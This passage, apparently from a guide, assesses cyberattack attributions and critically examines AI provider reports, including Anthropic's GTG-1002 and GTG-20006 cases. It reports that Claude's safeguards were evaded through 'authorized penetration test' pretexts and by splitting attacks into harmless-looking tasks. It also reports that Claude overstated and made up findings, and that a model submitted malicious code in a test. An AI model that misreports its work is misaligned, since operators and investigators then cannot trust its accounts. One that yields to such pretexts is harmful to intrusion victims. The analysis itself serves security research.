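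Evidence for the FBI's view accumulated slowly. In January 2015 the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had access to North Korean networks before the attack, which would explain both the government's confidence and its silence. A year later, researchers from Kaspersky and the security firm AlienVault connected the Sony malware to a series of earlier attacks. Their work brought the technical link to grade four, though Kaspersky took no position on which government was responsible.

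In September 2018, the US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* announced a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok. CyberScoop's *U.S. charges North Korean hacker over Sony, WannaCry incidents* reported that prosecutors alleged he worked through a front company called Chosun Expo and also acted for North Korea's military intelligence agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau. The complaint drew on searches of roughly a thousand email and social media accounts and gave far more detail than the FBI had in 2014. But no court has tested the evidence at a trial. PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018) noted that Park was thought to be in North Korea.

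The doubters were right that the FBI's published reasons were thin. Norse went further and treated that thinness as a reason to clear North Korea, but weak published evidence doesn't show that the accused is innocent. A grade-two accusation leaves the question open for outsiders, and in this case a reasonably full answer took almost four years.

#### TV5Monde, 2015

In April 2015, attackers took eleven channels of the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and seized its social media accounts. They called themselves the CyberCaliphate and posed as supporters of the Islamic State group, and at first people largely believed them.

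The security firm FireEye later found that the website where the attackers published stolen data was in the same address block as servers belonging to Sofacy, a group that researchers widely link to Russian intelligence. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade add that the registration details of the CyberCaliphate's official domain led to other known Sofacy domains. The CyberCaliphate also had no history before December 2014. Other researchers could check the address and the registration records, so this evidence was grade three. None of it is conclusive, because unrelated customers can rent neighbouring addresses from one hosting company. In April 2025, ten years after the attack, the French government formally blamed the GRU.

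The case for Russia began with small errors the attackers made in choosing a server and registering a domain. If they had been more careful, the public might still blame jihadists.

#### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

During the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018, malware disabled the games' computer systems. Security firms soon published similarities between the malware, which they named Olympic Destroyer, and the tools of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups. Anyone with a copy of the malware could check these similarities, which put them at grade three, but they linked the attack to three different countries.

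Researchers at Kaspersky then examined a small block of data that Microsoft's programming tools leave inside a finished program to record which versions of the tools built it. The block exactly matched one in North Korean malware, but the tools it listed could not have built the rest of the program. Someone had therefore copied the block from the North Korean malware to mislead analysts. Others could repeat the comparison, so the claim that the block was forged reached grade four. This finding removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not show who was responsible.

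Meanwhile, anonymous American officials had told the *Washington Post* in late February that Russian military spies had carried out the attack and tried to make it look North Korean. They gave no evidence that outsiders could check, but later evidence supported their claim. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six GRU officers over this and other attacks. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) says the attackers gave themselves away through errors such as reusing infrastructure. So for a while, the anonymous leak named the right country, while the best-documented clues included one forged to implicate North Korea. An observer in March 2018 could not have known this and would have been right not to trust either very far.

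#### Turla and the Iranian tools, disclosed in 2019

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in 2017 and 2018 about two hacking tools, Neuron and Nautilus, that Turla was using. In October 2019, the centre and the US National Security Agency revised this account, saying the tools were very likely Iranian. Turla had obtained them, searched the internet for machines that the Iranians had already broken into, and used the Iranians' control servers to spread its malware. The agencies thought the Iranian hackers were almost certainly unaware of this.

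A victim who traced one of Turla's attacks could have found real Iranian code and servers and blamed Iran. The agencies worked out what had happened by comparing many victims. In some cases, an address associated with the Iranian group had installed a tool that Turla later took over, a pattern that might never have shown up in one victim's logs.

The two agencies' advisory title described the operation as a way for Turla to reach more victims, and the confusion about who was responsible may have been only a side benefit. Coda Story interpreted the disclosure as an attempt to discourage false flags, which become dangerous if a state retaliates against the wrong country. The advisory contained technical indicators, but the conclusion about who was using whose tools depended heavily on what the two agencies could see, so that part of the claim was at grade two for most outsiders.

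### How often are attributions wrong?

These five cases show that first impressions can be badly wrong, and that forged or borrowed evidence has fooled professionals. No government in these cases formally accused a state that later turned out to be the wrong one. That is mildly reassuring, but the cases can't be used to estimate an error rate. They are famous partly because someone eventually solved them, and The Cipher Brief points out that a successful false flag is never recognized as one. If a government has successfully framed another, the case may be recorded as a correct attribution.

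Better data would take a list of accusations, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and compare each with an independent finding of who was responsible. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* refers to a study of 164 official attributions by Australia, Germany, Japan and the United States, but that study examined how governments conducted and explained attributions, not how often they were wrong. Egloff's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* observes that states have become better at attribution and that much of the significant activity now has a named culprit, but the number of named culprits does not measure accuracy either.

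Anyone counting errors would also have to decide whether naming the right state but the wrong unit is an error. In January 2022, attackers using malware called WhisperGate damaged Ukrainian government systems and left messages that made them look Polish. The security firm ESET attributed the attack, with varying degrees of confidence, to Sandworm, a unit of the GRU, and CrowdStrike saw similarities to Sandworm's earlier work. Microsoft tracked the attackers as a separate group. In 2024, US prosecutors charged members of a different GRU unit, 29155. All three companies linked the attack to Russian military intelligence, so they agreed on the state, and ESET's error was about the unit.

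Adamov and Carlsson gave the technical traces of WhisperGate to eight statistical classifiers trained on the habits of ten known groups. Five wrongly ranked Sandworm first, while three picked the group behind the attack. ChatGPT also chose Sandworm, giving it a likelihood of 80% and four other groups between 55 and 70% each. The five figures add up to 330%, so they cannot be the chances that each group alone was responsible. The results improved when the researchers gave the model more threat intelligence or extra training. Their test covers a single attack, but it suggests that investigators can use similar methods and tools to identify a family of attackers more reliably than the particular unit.

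### Why honest accusers hold evidence back

An accuser may have excellent evidence and still publish little of it. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied this problem in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), using intelligence about secret nuclear programmes. A state that discovers a violation often wants to expose it, but publishing the evidence may reveal the informant, satellite or intercepted line it came from. The violator can then arrest the informant or change its communications, and the accuser can no longer see what it does next.

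Carnegie and Carson think an international body can ease the dilemma if it can receive and protect secrets. They found that states shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency as it got better at protecting information. Without such a body, an accuser has to either publish its intelligence or ask the public to trust its claim.

Attackers also learn from published evidence what gave them away, and Rid and Buchanan describe how quickly some react. The operators of Careto dismantled their network within an hour of Kaspersky's report. After Mandiant exposed APT1, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until nearly 160 days after publication. Victims gained some relief, but investigators could no longer watch the old servers. Security firms also have a commercial reason for secrecy, because they sell detailed reports to customers.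 Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade warn that this secrecy prevents qualified outsiders from verifying the work.

Withholding evidence also has a drawback, because other researchers cannot add to a case they never see. Rid and Buchanan give the example of Stuxnet, which several companies worked out by analysing different parts of the code. EU Cyber Direct adds that detailed evidence makes it harder for the accused to offer another explanation and makes sanctions based on it look more legitimate. It says governments should aim for "reasonable transparency" and can often disclose who the victims were, when the attack took place, which methods the attackers used, and how confident the government is. Step six covers whether governments have any duty to disclose this information.

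A dishonest accuser can also claim to be protecting its sources, and an outsider cannot distinguish a government with an agent in the enemy's ministry from one with only a suspicion. An honest accuser that has misread its evidence will make the same claim, and secrecy makes the error harder to catch. Missing evidence therefore doesn't show whether the accuser is honest, and an appeal to secrecy should not make anyone more confident in the accusation.

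Readers can still ask whether the need to protect sources explains what is missing. It is a good reason to withhold an intercepted phone call or the name of an informant, but a weaker reason to withhold the date of the attack or the type of victim. An accuser may hold back file fingerprints for a few weeks to keep watching the same malware on other networks, but that reason no longer applies once the attackers have abandoned it. A government also earns some trust if it has later released evidence supporting its earlier accusations. If it never releases any, outsiders have no way to know whether it was right.

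## Step three: asking what the accuser could see

An accuser publishes only part of what it knows, and what it knows depends on what it could observe. A hotel that finds intruders in its Wi-Fi system, a security firm with software on thousands of computers and an AI company whose model wrote the malware can give honest accounts of the same operation that have little in common.

| Observer | Usually sees | Usually misses |
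|---|---|---|
| Victim | What intruders did on its own network | Other victims, and the planning |
| Security firm | The same malware and servers at many customers | Networks without its products, and the attackers' discussions |
| AI company | Prompts, outputs, plans, drafts, account and payment details | Work on other models, steps people took by hand, and who gave the orders |
| Intelligence service | Intercepted messages and informants' reports | Varies, and outsiders rarely find out |

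### What provider records show

An AI company can see attackers prepare when they use its model to choose targets, draft messages and fix broken code. The company's records may include plans and failed attempts that no victim ever sees. Anthropic points out that an AI company may see people building an influence campaign, while a social media site usually notices it after the posts are circulating.

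One of its cases concerns a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who produced propaganda for a local radio station. To listeners, it would have sounded like local news. The user had Claude score the staff's articles, recommend whom to dismiss, and write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent".

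When AI agents carry out an intrusion, the company may also see the commands they send to a victim's machines and the results that come back. In the past, usually only the victim or its security firm could recover that material.

But prompts record what users told a model, and users sometimes lie. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) recounts how the hackers who broke into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026 got past a model's safeguards by calling the attack an "authorized penetration test". Some users may also boast. Criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could control the electric-car chargers in its customers' homes, and Anthropic explicitly reported this as their claim.

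### What provider records leave out

Attackers often use several companies' models, and each company sees only the activity on its own. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security firm's research team, examined a server that a hacker in Zhuhai, China, had accidentally left open in 2026. The hacker had set up tools for at least seven families of models, including DeepSeek, Claude and GPT. DeepSeek ran the automated attacks. The Claude history contained ten entries, which were connection tests, model checks and a request to install software, so Anthropic's own records would have shown only someone trying to get a program to work.

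Some planning never involves a model. In the Bangui case, the user kept returning with ready-made templates and instructions, so Anthropic concluded that most of the planning had happened elsewhere. The company also says it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live, and then relies on public research and data from other platforms. It may lack records even of activity on its own service. It reports that researchers tied to foreign state institutions abused "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs.

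Provider records are often weakest on who gave the orders. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but could not confirm which clients paid for the articles and found no sign that a government was directing them. It called the Bangui operation "Russian state-directed" and linked the user to an influence network that analysts think Russia's foreign intelligence service took over in late 2023. However, that investigation began with a tip from outside researchers, All Eyes on Wagner, who also independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

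An AI system sometimes carries out an attack that nobody ordered. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, although no state had intended the attack.

### GTG-20006: how much of the evidence is independent?

Anthropic's account of GTG-20006, the Russian-speaking group in its September 2026 report, illustrates what a provider can contribute to an accusation against a state. One operator used the name "JackPoterz". The group copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and spent several days taking apart stolen software for a drone's vision system. It took over WhatsApp accounts, including those of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and changed their DNS records, the entries that direct a device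 to a website, so that guests' traffic went to the group's servers.

Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations in the group's "operational planning, reconnaissance, and live operations". CyberScoop reported this as a campaign that "hit" more than 20 organisations. An AI provider can see whom attackers intend to target, so its count may include organisations the attackers never broke into.

The group's focus on Ukraine's military and drone suppliers is decent evidence that its work served Russian interests, but a contractor or a freelance seller of secrets might choose the same targets. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, a theft that the war in Ukraine doesn't obviously explain.

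To connect the group to a particular Russian agency, Anthropic relied on "public reporting" about Midnight Blizzard. It mentions one such report, Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), which covers the hotel Wi-Fi attacks. Blaming Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, on this basis takes three judgements:

- Anthropic's GTG-20006 is the group Microsoft saw hijacking hotel Wi-Fi, which Microsoft calls Storm-2945.
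- Storm-2945 is part of Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft bases this on similar victims, similar ways of extracting email and approaching people through messaging apps, and technical similarities to another Midnight Blizzard sub-group.
- Midnight Blizzard belongs to the SVR, as the US and British governments say.

Anthropic's records bear mainly on the first of these, and they seem to match Microsoft's well. Anthropic lists malware called CloudSyncSvc, while Microsoft found a program disguised as "Cloud Sync Service". Both companies describe fake software updates and malware that stops a computer from receiving new virus definitions. These details suggest that the companies were watching the same attackers, but they don't show who employed those attackers.

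The companies also did not work entirely separately. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for "collaboration and support" during its investigation. If Anthropic's information helped Microsoft reach its conclusion, any agreement between their attributions partly reflects Anthropic's own evidence. The companies do not say who contributed what, so their accounts count as less than two independent sources.

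The hijacking method can't identify the agency either. According to Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026), the military intelligence group Forest Blizzard had been hijacking DNS requests through home and small-office routers since at least August 2025. Microsoft noted the similarity when it attributed the hotel attacks to Storm-2945. An analyst who considered only the method could have named the wrong Russian service.

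The security firm ReliaQuest reported the hotel attacks about a week before Microsoft did. It found that intruders were sending guests to fake Microsoft login pages (Paganini, 2026, *Hackers Hijack Hotel Wi-Fi to Steal Microsoft 365 Credentials*). ReliaQuest thought the intruders wanted corporate travellers' accounts, whereas Anthropic saw a particular interest in people connected with Ukraine. Both may be right, because a firm studying hijacked networks sees everyone the attackers caught, while an AI provider may see which people they were looking for. ReliaQuest's work is good evidence that the attacks happened, whoever was behind them.

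Outsiders can also check some of the technical evidence. Microsoft published four domains, six internet addresses and two file fingerprints. Anthropic named seven pieces of malware and included indicators of compromise in its report. On the four-grade scale from step two, the hijackings and malware reach at least grade three. The link to the SVR reaches only grade two, because Microsoft lists the kinds of similarity it found but not the detailed comparisons.

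Microsoft's security software can alert customers to activity "linked to a Russian state-sponsored threat actor". Microsoft warns that unrelated attackers might trigger this alert, so receiving it does not confirm that Russia was responsible.

### When the account holder is not the attacker

Provider records can also point to the wrong person. An API key is a code that lets software use a model through the key owner's account. Someone who steals a key can use the model at the owner's expense and hide their identity, because the provider's records show the owner's account. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. In another case, criminals used one victim's key for about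 three weeks to attack other organisations.

If a provider took such records at face value, it could accuse a victim of carrying out the attack. If a spy stole a key from a company abroad, the records might also point to the wrong country, even if the spy forged nothing. Anthropic recognised the theft in the cases it published, but any theft it missed would look like misuse by a customer.

People who use resellers or proxies reach the provider through someone else's account. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so many users there go through middlemen. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations" that make requests harder to trace, and adds that some services automatically obscure information about their users. According to Anthropic, one proxy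 network used by the Chinese AI company Moonshot had 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which seemed to be in Singapore and Japan.

Several organisations may also share an account. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who assumed that one customer had written everything in such an account could build an accusation against a single person from a spy's questions and a student's.

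Some users may reach a model without knowing it. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests. One came from a user Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army. The user, who believed the answers came from Moonshot's Kimi model, uploaded surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek relayed requests from someone handling data for a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry, and from engineers building a police system in China.

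If Anthropic is right, "Chinese military uses Claude for surveillance" could be literally true and still mislead, because the user had chosen a Chinese model and had not tried to get around American restrictions. The records support a claim that someone was tracking this person. The army connection is plausible because some of the cameras stood outside army facilities, but a police force or a contractor could hold the same footage.

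Relaying can also mislead investigators in the other direction. Anthropic says DeepSeek picked out some users who reached it through coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and relayed their requests to Claude. So finding DeepSeek set up on a hacker's computer may not prove which model did the work.

### Does skill still point to a state?

The older habit of inferring government backing from skill relied on differences between types of attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes states as having large teams and some of the most advanced tools, while criminal groups can be fairly skilled and hacktivists tend to have less money and ability.

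Anthropic's best evidence that skill has become an unreliable signal is GTG-50029, a hacktivist it believes worked alone. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14, partly by exploiting a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. They also built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen records so that others could look up people linked to a political movement. Anthropic also says the automated method it described in the GTG-1002 case has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by free tools such as PentAGI.

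A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one in ten state campaigns used to reach a certain level of skill, but only one in 200 other campaigns did. Skill at that level was then 20 times as probable if a state was behind the attack. If AI lets one in 20 of the other campaigns reach the same level, the ratio drops to two. These numbers are invented, but they show how AI can reduce skill to very weak evidence of state involvement.

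Anthropic's argument has limits. It chose its most notable cases, so they show what one person can do with AI but not how many people are doing it. It also says the attacks relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Some operations still need things that a model can't supply. The makers of Stuxnet needed centrifuges to test it on, and an attacker may need an informant inside the target. A reader who sees the argument that "only a state could have done this" should look for a requirement of that kind, because a large number of victims or well-written malware is no longer enough to support it.

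Anthropic thinks intent is now the main difference between state hackers and other hackers. GTG-20006 took drone designs, while criminals demanded ransoms. But outsiders have to infer intent from what the hackers targeted and stole, and hackers for hire may steal for whoever pays. Lohn notes that some criminal groups include state hackers working in their spare time, so the categories overlapped before attackers had AI.

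### Imitation, and AI that helps investigators

AI also weakens clues based on style. Planting convincing foreign slang once took some skill, but a model can now write it in seconds. Analysts link attacks partly through similarities in the code, but GTG-20006's agents rewrote malware whenever security software detected it, which could gradually remove those similarities. Microsoft found detailed, consistently written comments in one of the group's programs and suspected that AI had helped write it. The style of code may reveal more about the model than the group using it if many groups let models write their code.

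Attackers can also ask a model to copy someone else. In the Bangui case, the propagandists exported posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels to analyse and clone the channels' style. They also forged government documents from original design files. A hacker could have a model imitate another group's code and spelling mistakes. This would make a simple false flag easier, but the imitator would still need access to the other group's servers or private source code to leave more persuasive traces.

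Some researchers expect AI to help investigators more than it hinders them. Adamov and Carlsson conclude from their study of WhisperGate, the 2022 attack on Ukraine, that properly tuned AI "is capable of solving the attribution challenge", but their results don't support so strong a claim. They trained their eight classifiers on ten groups that they describe as Russian, so the classifiers could not have attributed the attack to another country, however well an attacker had framed it. Five classifiers wrongly chose Sandworm, four of them with 69 to 94% confidence.

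ChatGPT may also have been repeating published opinions, including mistaken ones, instead of working from the traces. The file that Adamov and Carlsson gave it did not name any hacking group, but it did name the WhisperGate malware, and ChatGPT wrote that others had tied it to Sandworm. A fairer test would use attacks that nobody had written about when the model was trained. For now, AI looks more useful for sorting large amounts of evidence and suggesting suspects than for deciding who was responsible.

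### Attacks that no AI company reports

The hacker in Zhuhai attacked more than 460 targets, using both AI agents and manual work. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 learned how the campaign worked because an agent made a mistake. When told over Telegram to start a file server, the agent ran it from the hacker's home directory, which exposed keys, target lists and records of its own attacks. The agent's attacks had failed, but the hacker manually stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

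OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had already disabled an account it believes was connected to the campaign. DeepSeek may have had much fuller records, because the hacker used its online service directly. Lee says the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal misuse.

When attackers download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and run it on their own computers, no provider has records of its use. Outsiders also lack provider evidence when a company that runs an online service has published none, but that company could still investigate, and police could ask it for records.

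In August 2026 the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 said Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they started using DeepSeek and other open models. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that the researchers could not always identify the model. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has few safeguards (Perez Izquierdo, *DeepSeek y los hackers de Xi Jinping*, 2026).

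The increase may be real, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused it. The groups might have hired more people or received new orders, or TeamT5 might have become better at spotting them. Without provider records, TeamT5 had to attribute the attacks by the older method of recognising groups from their activity. The Israeli firm Dream, which investigated the July attack on Taiwan's government, also could not determine which model the attackers had used.

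News coverage sometimes makes the state link sound stronger than the research does. Perez Izquierdo covers the Zhuhai hacker under a headline about "Xi Jinping's hackers". Unit 42 had described "an opportunistic exploit operator" whose automated attacks targeted systems inside China, and its attribution does not mention the Chinese government. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, stayed closer to Unit 42's account and described a Chinese-speaking individual.

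All this skews which AI-enabled attacks become public. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI look for misuse and publish what they find, so American models probably make up a larger share of known cases than of all cases. Attackers who most want to stay hidden have good reason to avoid those models. Known cases may therefore overrepresent attackers who were careless or who needed the best models enough to risk detection. The lack of a report from an AI company is very weak evidence that the attackers did not use AI.

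Which countries are accused also depends partly on where companies look. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it suspects an account is operating from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. In one review, it searched 30 days of activity "associated with adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search that starts with adversaries' institutions can't find similar work by an ally. The number of cases AI companies publish about each country therefore can't show which governments misuse AI most.

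## Anthropic's November 2025 report: a case examined

In November 2025, Anthropic accused the group GTG-1002 of having Claude carry out most of an espionage campaign. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, but the company described the case in at least five documents over ten months, so readers can compare the versions.

### What Anthropic said happened

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, said in written testimony to Congress (2025) that an automated system had flagged it within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days, investigators banned accounts and traced the campaign's extent. They concluded that the group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into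 "a handful". SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17%, which assumes three to five break-ins.

According to Anthropic, the operators had built a program that ran Claude Code, the company's coding tool, together with ordinary hacking software. Once a person entered a target, the program split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time and gave them to separate copies of Claude. To get past Claude's safeguards, the operators claimed to work for a cybersecurity firm that was testing its clients' defences. Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use the stolen passwords and which data to keep.

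Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, with people contributing the other 10 to 20%.

Anthropic also admitted that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results. Anthropic's investigators faced the same problem, because some of their records were Claude's own accounts of its success. The company says it "validated" the handful of break-ins but doesn't say how. Confirmation from the victims would be much better evidence than Claude's own report that it had got in.

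### Why Anthropic blamed China

The full report states as fact that "a Chinese state-sponsored group" ran the operation, but gives no reasons for the attribution. A New York Times story carried by The Star, *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), pointed out this omission and added that Anthropic had not identified the targets.

A few passages in the report could be read as weak evidence that a state was involved. Anthropic called the operation "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated", but professional work is no longer a good sign of a state, for the reasons given in step three. Anthropic also said the group seemed to have handed its access to other teams once the first break-ins had served their purpose, but criminals sell access to one another too.

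The company gave its reasons elsewhere. Within days, its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, gave an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose. A month later, Graham gave Congress a similar list and added that the operators took lunch breaks. His main technical evidence was the network the group had used to hide where it was connecting from.

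The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence if it involves servers that only one group controls. Investigators who already know who runs a network can use it to identify its users, even if it was built to hide them. But neither man named the earlier groups or described what matched, so outsiders can't tell whether the overlap was close or superficial.

Office hours are weak evidence because China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia, and private contractors keep office hours too. A holiday would narrow the list of countries, but Klein and Graham did not say which one they meant. The attacks that Anthropic has dated seem to have run from about the start of September until late that month, before China's National Day holiday begins on 1 October, though the operators may have been active for longer. Readers could judge the holiday evidence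 if Anthropic named the day.

The targets are hard to assess without their names, because many governments and some companies would like to read the files of technology firms and chemical manufacturers.

The hours and the holiday are also evidence only about the country. The link to the government depends on the infrastructure and the targets, the two points on which Anthropic has published least. On the scale from step two, the full report's claim about China is grade one, a bare assertion. The interview and the testimony raise it to grade two.

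### How the wording changed

In June 2026, three Anthropic employees returned to the case. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared 832 banned accounts and gave GTG-1002 the highest possible risk score, 100. In describing the group's methods they did not mention China. Anthropic's descriptions of the group run as follows:

| Date | Document | Description |
|---|---|---|
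| 13 November 2025 | Full report | "a Chinese state-sponsored group" |
| 13 November 2025 | Announcement | The same, but "we assess with high confidence" |
| 17 December 2025 | Graham's testimony | "High confidence" that the Chinese Communist Party sponsored the group, and elsewhere that the group was "affiliated with" the party |
| 3 June 2026 | Guru and colleagues | An espionage campaign, with no country named |
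| September 2026 | Misuse report | "a suspected state-sponsored campaign" |

The full report omits the caution in the announcement, though Anthropic published both on the same day. Graham's two verbs also differ in meaning, since a group can be affiliated with a party that doesn't pay or direct it.

The change to "suspected" may mean that Anthropic is less confident than it was, but the company gives no reason for it where the phrase appears. The September 2026 report uses "suspected state-sponsored groups" as a general label for one class of attacker, so the company may have applied its usual wording to an old case without reconsidering the evidence. It would be wrong to report the new wording as a withdrawal, or to quote the "high confidence" of 2025 as the company's current view without mentioning the later phrase.

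Anthropic's announcement originally said that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. The next day Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and noted the change at the foot of the page. The first figure was too high by a factor of perhaps a thousand. An error that size in a major accusation suggests hasty checking, although the company fixed it quickly and openly. Anthropic did not change the number of targets, the 80 to 90% figure or the link to China.

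### Testing the critics' objections

Many security specialists disliked the report, for reasons that are worth keeping apart because they bear on different claims.

Critics most often complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that there was "nothing in the report" that defenders could act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a specialist known as djnn, who wrote that such reports normally include indicators and that little in this one was verifiable. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier on another group with suspected links to China. Volexity also thought the group was using language models, and its report included indicators. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer.

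Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has sharing agreements, but that this was "not something that we wanted to share with the general public". He did not explain why. The company also says it notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some outsiders may well have been able to check parts of the account, but the public could not. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the victims' names and the prompts that fooled Claude. Its reason for withholding the attackers' internet addresses is less clear, and in September 2026 it published such addresses for some criminal groups. The critics are right that the report was nearly useless to defenders and that readers couldn't verify it, but this doesn't show that the attack was invented.

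Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* both reported doubts about the claim that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, the US cyber defence agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but wrote that nobody outside the company could tell which tasks AI had sped up or how reliable its output was.

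Anthropic has not been consistent about what its 80 to 90% figure measures. It credited AI with that share of "tactical operations" in the full report, of "the campaign" in the announcement, and of the campaign's "tasks" in Graham's testimony. The claim about tactical operations is the narrowest and the easiest to believe. A share of the whole campaign ought to include building the framework, which Klein said was the hardest part of the system and was done by people.

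Anthropic says it based the figure on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. Several requests a second is too fast for someone typing, so the process was automated. But ordinary scanning software is fast too, so speed can't show how much of the judgement was Claude's. The report's examples are more informative. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. If shorter reviews followed shorter runs, the person accounted for only 3 or 4% of the total time. That is well below 10 to 20%, so apparently either Anthropic was not counting hours or the example was not typical.

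The announcement also mentions "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" for people in each hacking campaign. This partly answers Easterly, who had asked how often humans stepped in. But a few decisions can matter more than thousands of routine commands, and James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the New York Times that "human orchestration still anchors key elements". Klein likewise told CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic, and said the same work would have taken a team of about ten. Graham gave Congress the same number as a "preliminary estimate" and cited the 80 to 90% figure in support, so the team-size estimate is hardly independent of that figure.

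Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that security products already detected them. Anthropic had said much the same. Its report describes standard network scanners and password crackers, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new methods of attack. Guru and colleagues add that Claude Code ran on Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with hacking tools. The objection is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Claude invented a new kind of attack, but it doesn't address Anthropic's claim that an AI had joined familiar steps together with little supervision.

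The ordinary tools weaken the case against China, though few critics made this point. GTG-1002 used hardly any custom malware that analysts could compare with earlier attacks. Its list of techniques doesn't stand out either. Guru and colleagues counted 30, and dozens of medium-risk accounts in their data used a comparable number. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes this as a general problem. It reports experiments in which AI agents imitated particular hacking groups on simulated networks, and argues that real attackers may become harder to tell apart as they adopt such agents. If so, the overlap in "behaviour" that Klein mentioned needs to be more distinctive than a choice of tools.

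One puzzle in the case is why Chinese spies would use a closely watched American service. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why they needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that in their position she would have built something in-house. She concluded that "they did want to be seen", perhaps as a message to Washington.

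Graham said that American models were the best available, and attributed this to US limits on selling advanced chips to China. That explanation suits Anthropic, which supports those limits, but his claim about the models is reasonable even without the claim about chips. State hackers had also used monitored American models before, as OpenAI's February 2024 cases show. The choice of Claude is therefore only slightly surprising if a state was responsible, which makes it weak evidence against the accusation. Saade's theory that the group wanted to be caught fits the facts less well, because the group hid its connections, spread the work over many accounts and lied to Claude about its purpose. But the choice of Claude doesn't support Anthropic's accusation either, since a criminal or a contractor would have had just as much reason to choose a capable model.

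Finally, some critics thought the report was self-promotion. The researcher Daniel Card called it "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said Anthropic was frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta competed with Anthropic and released open models, so LeCun had an interest as well. The November report recommends sharing threat information and strengthening safeguards, but does not recommend limits on open models.

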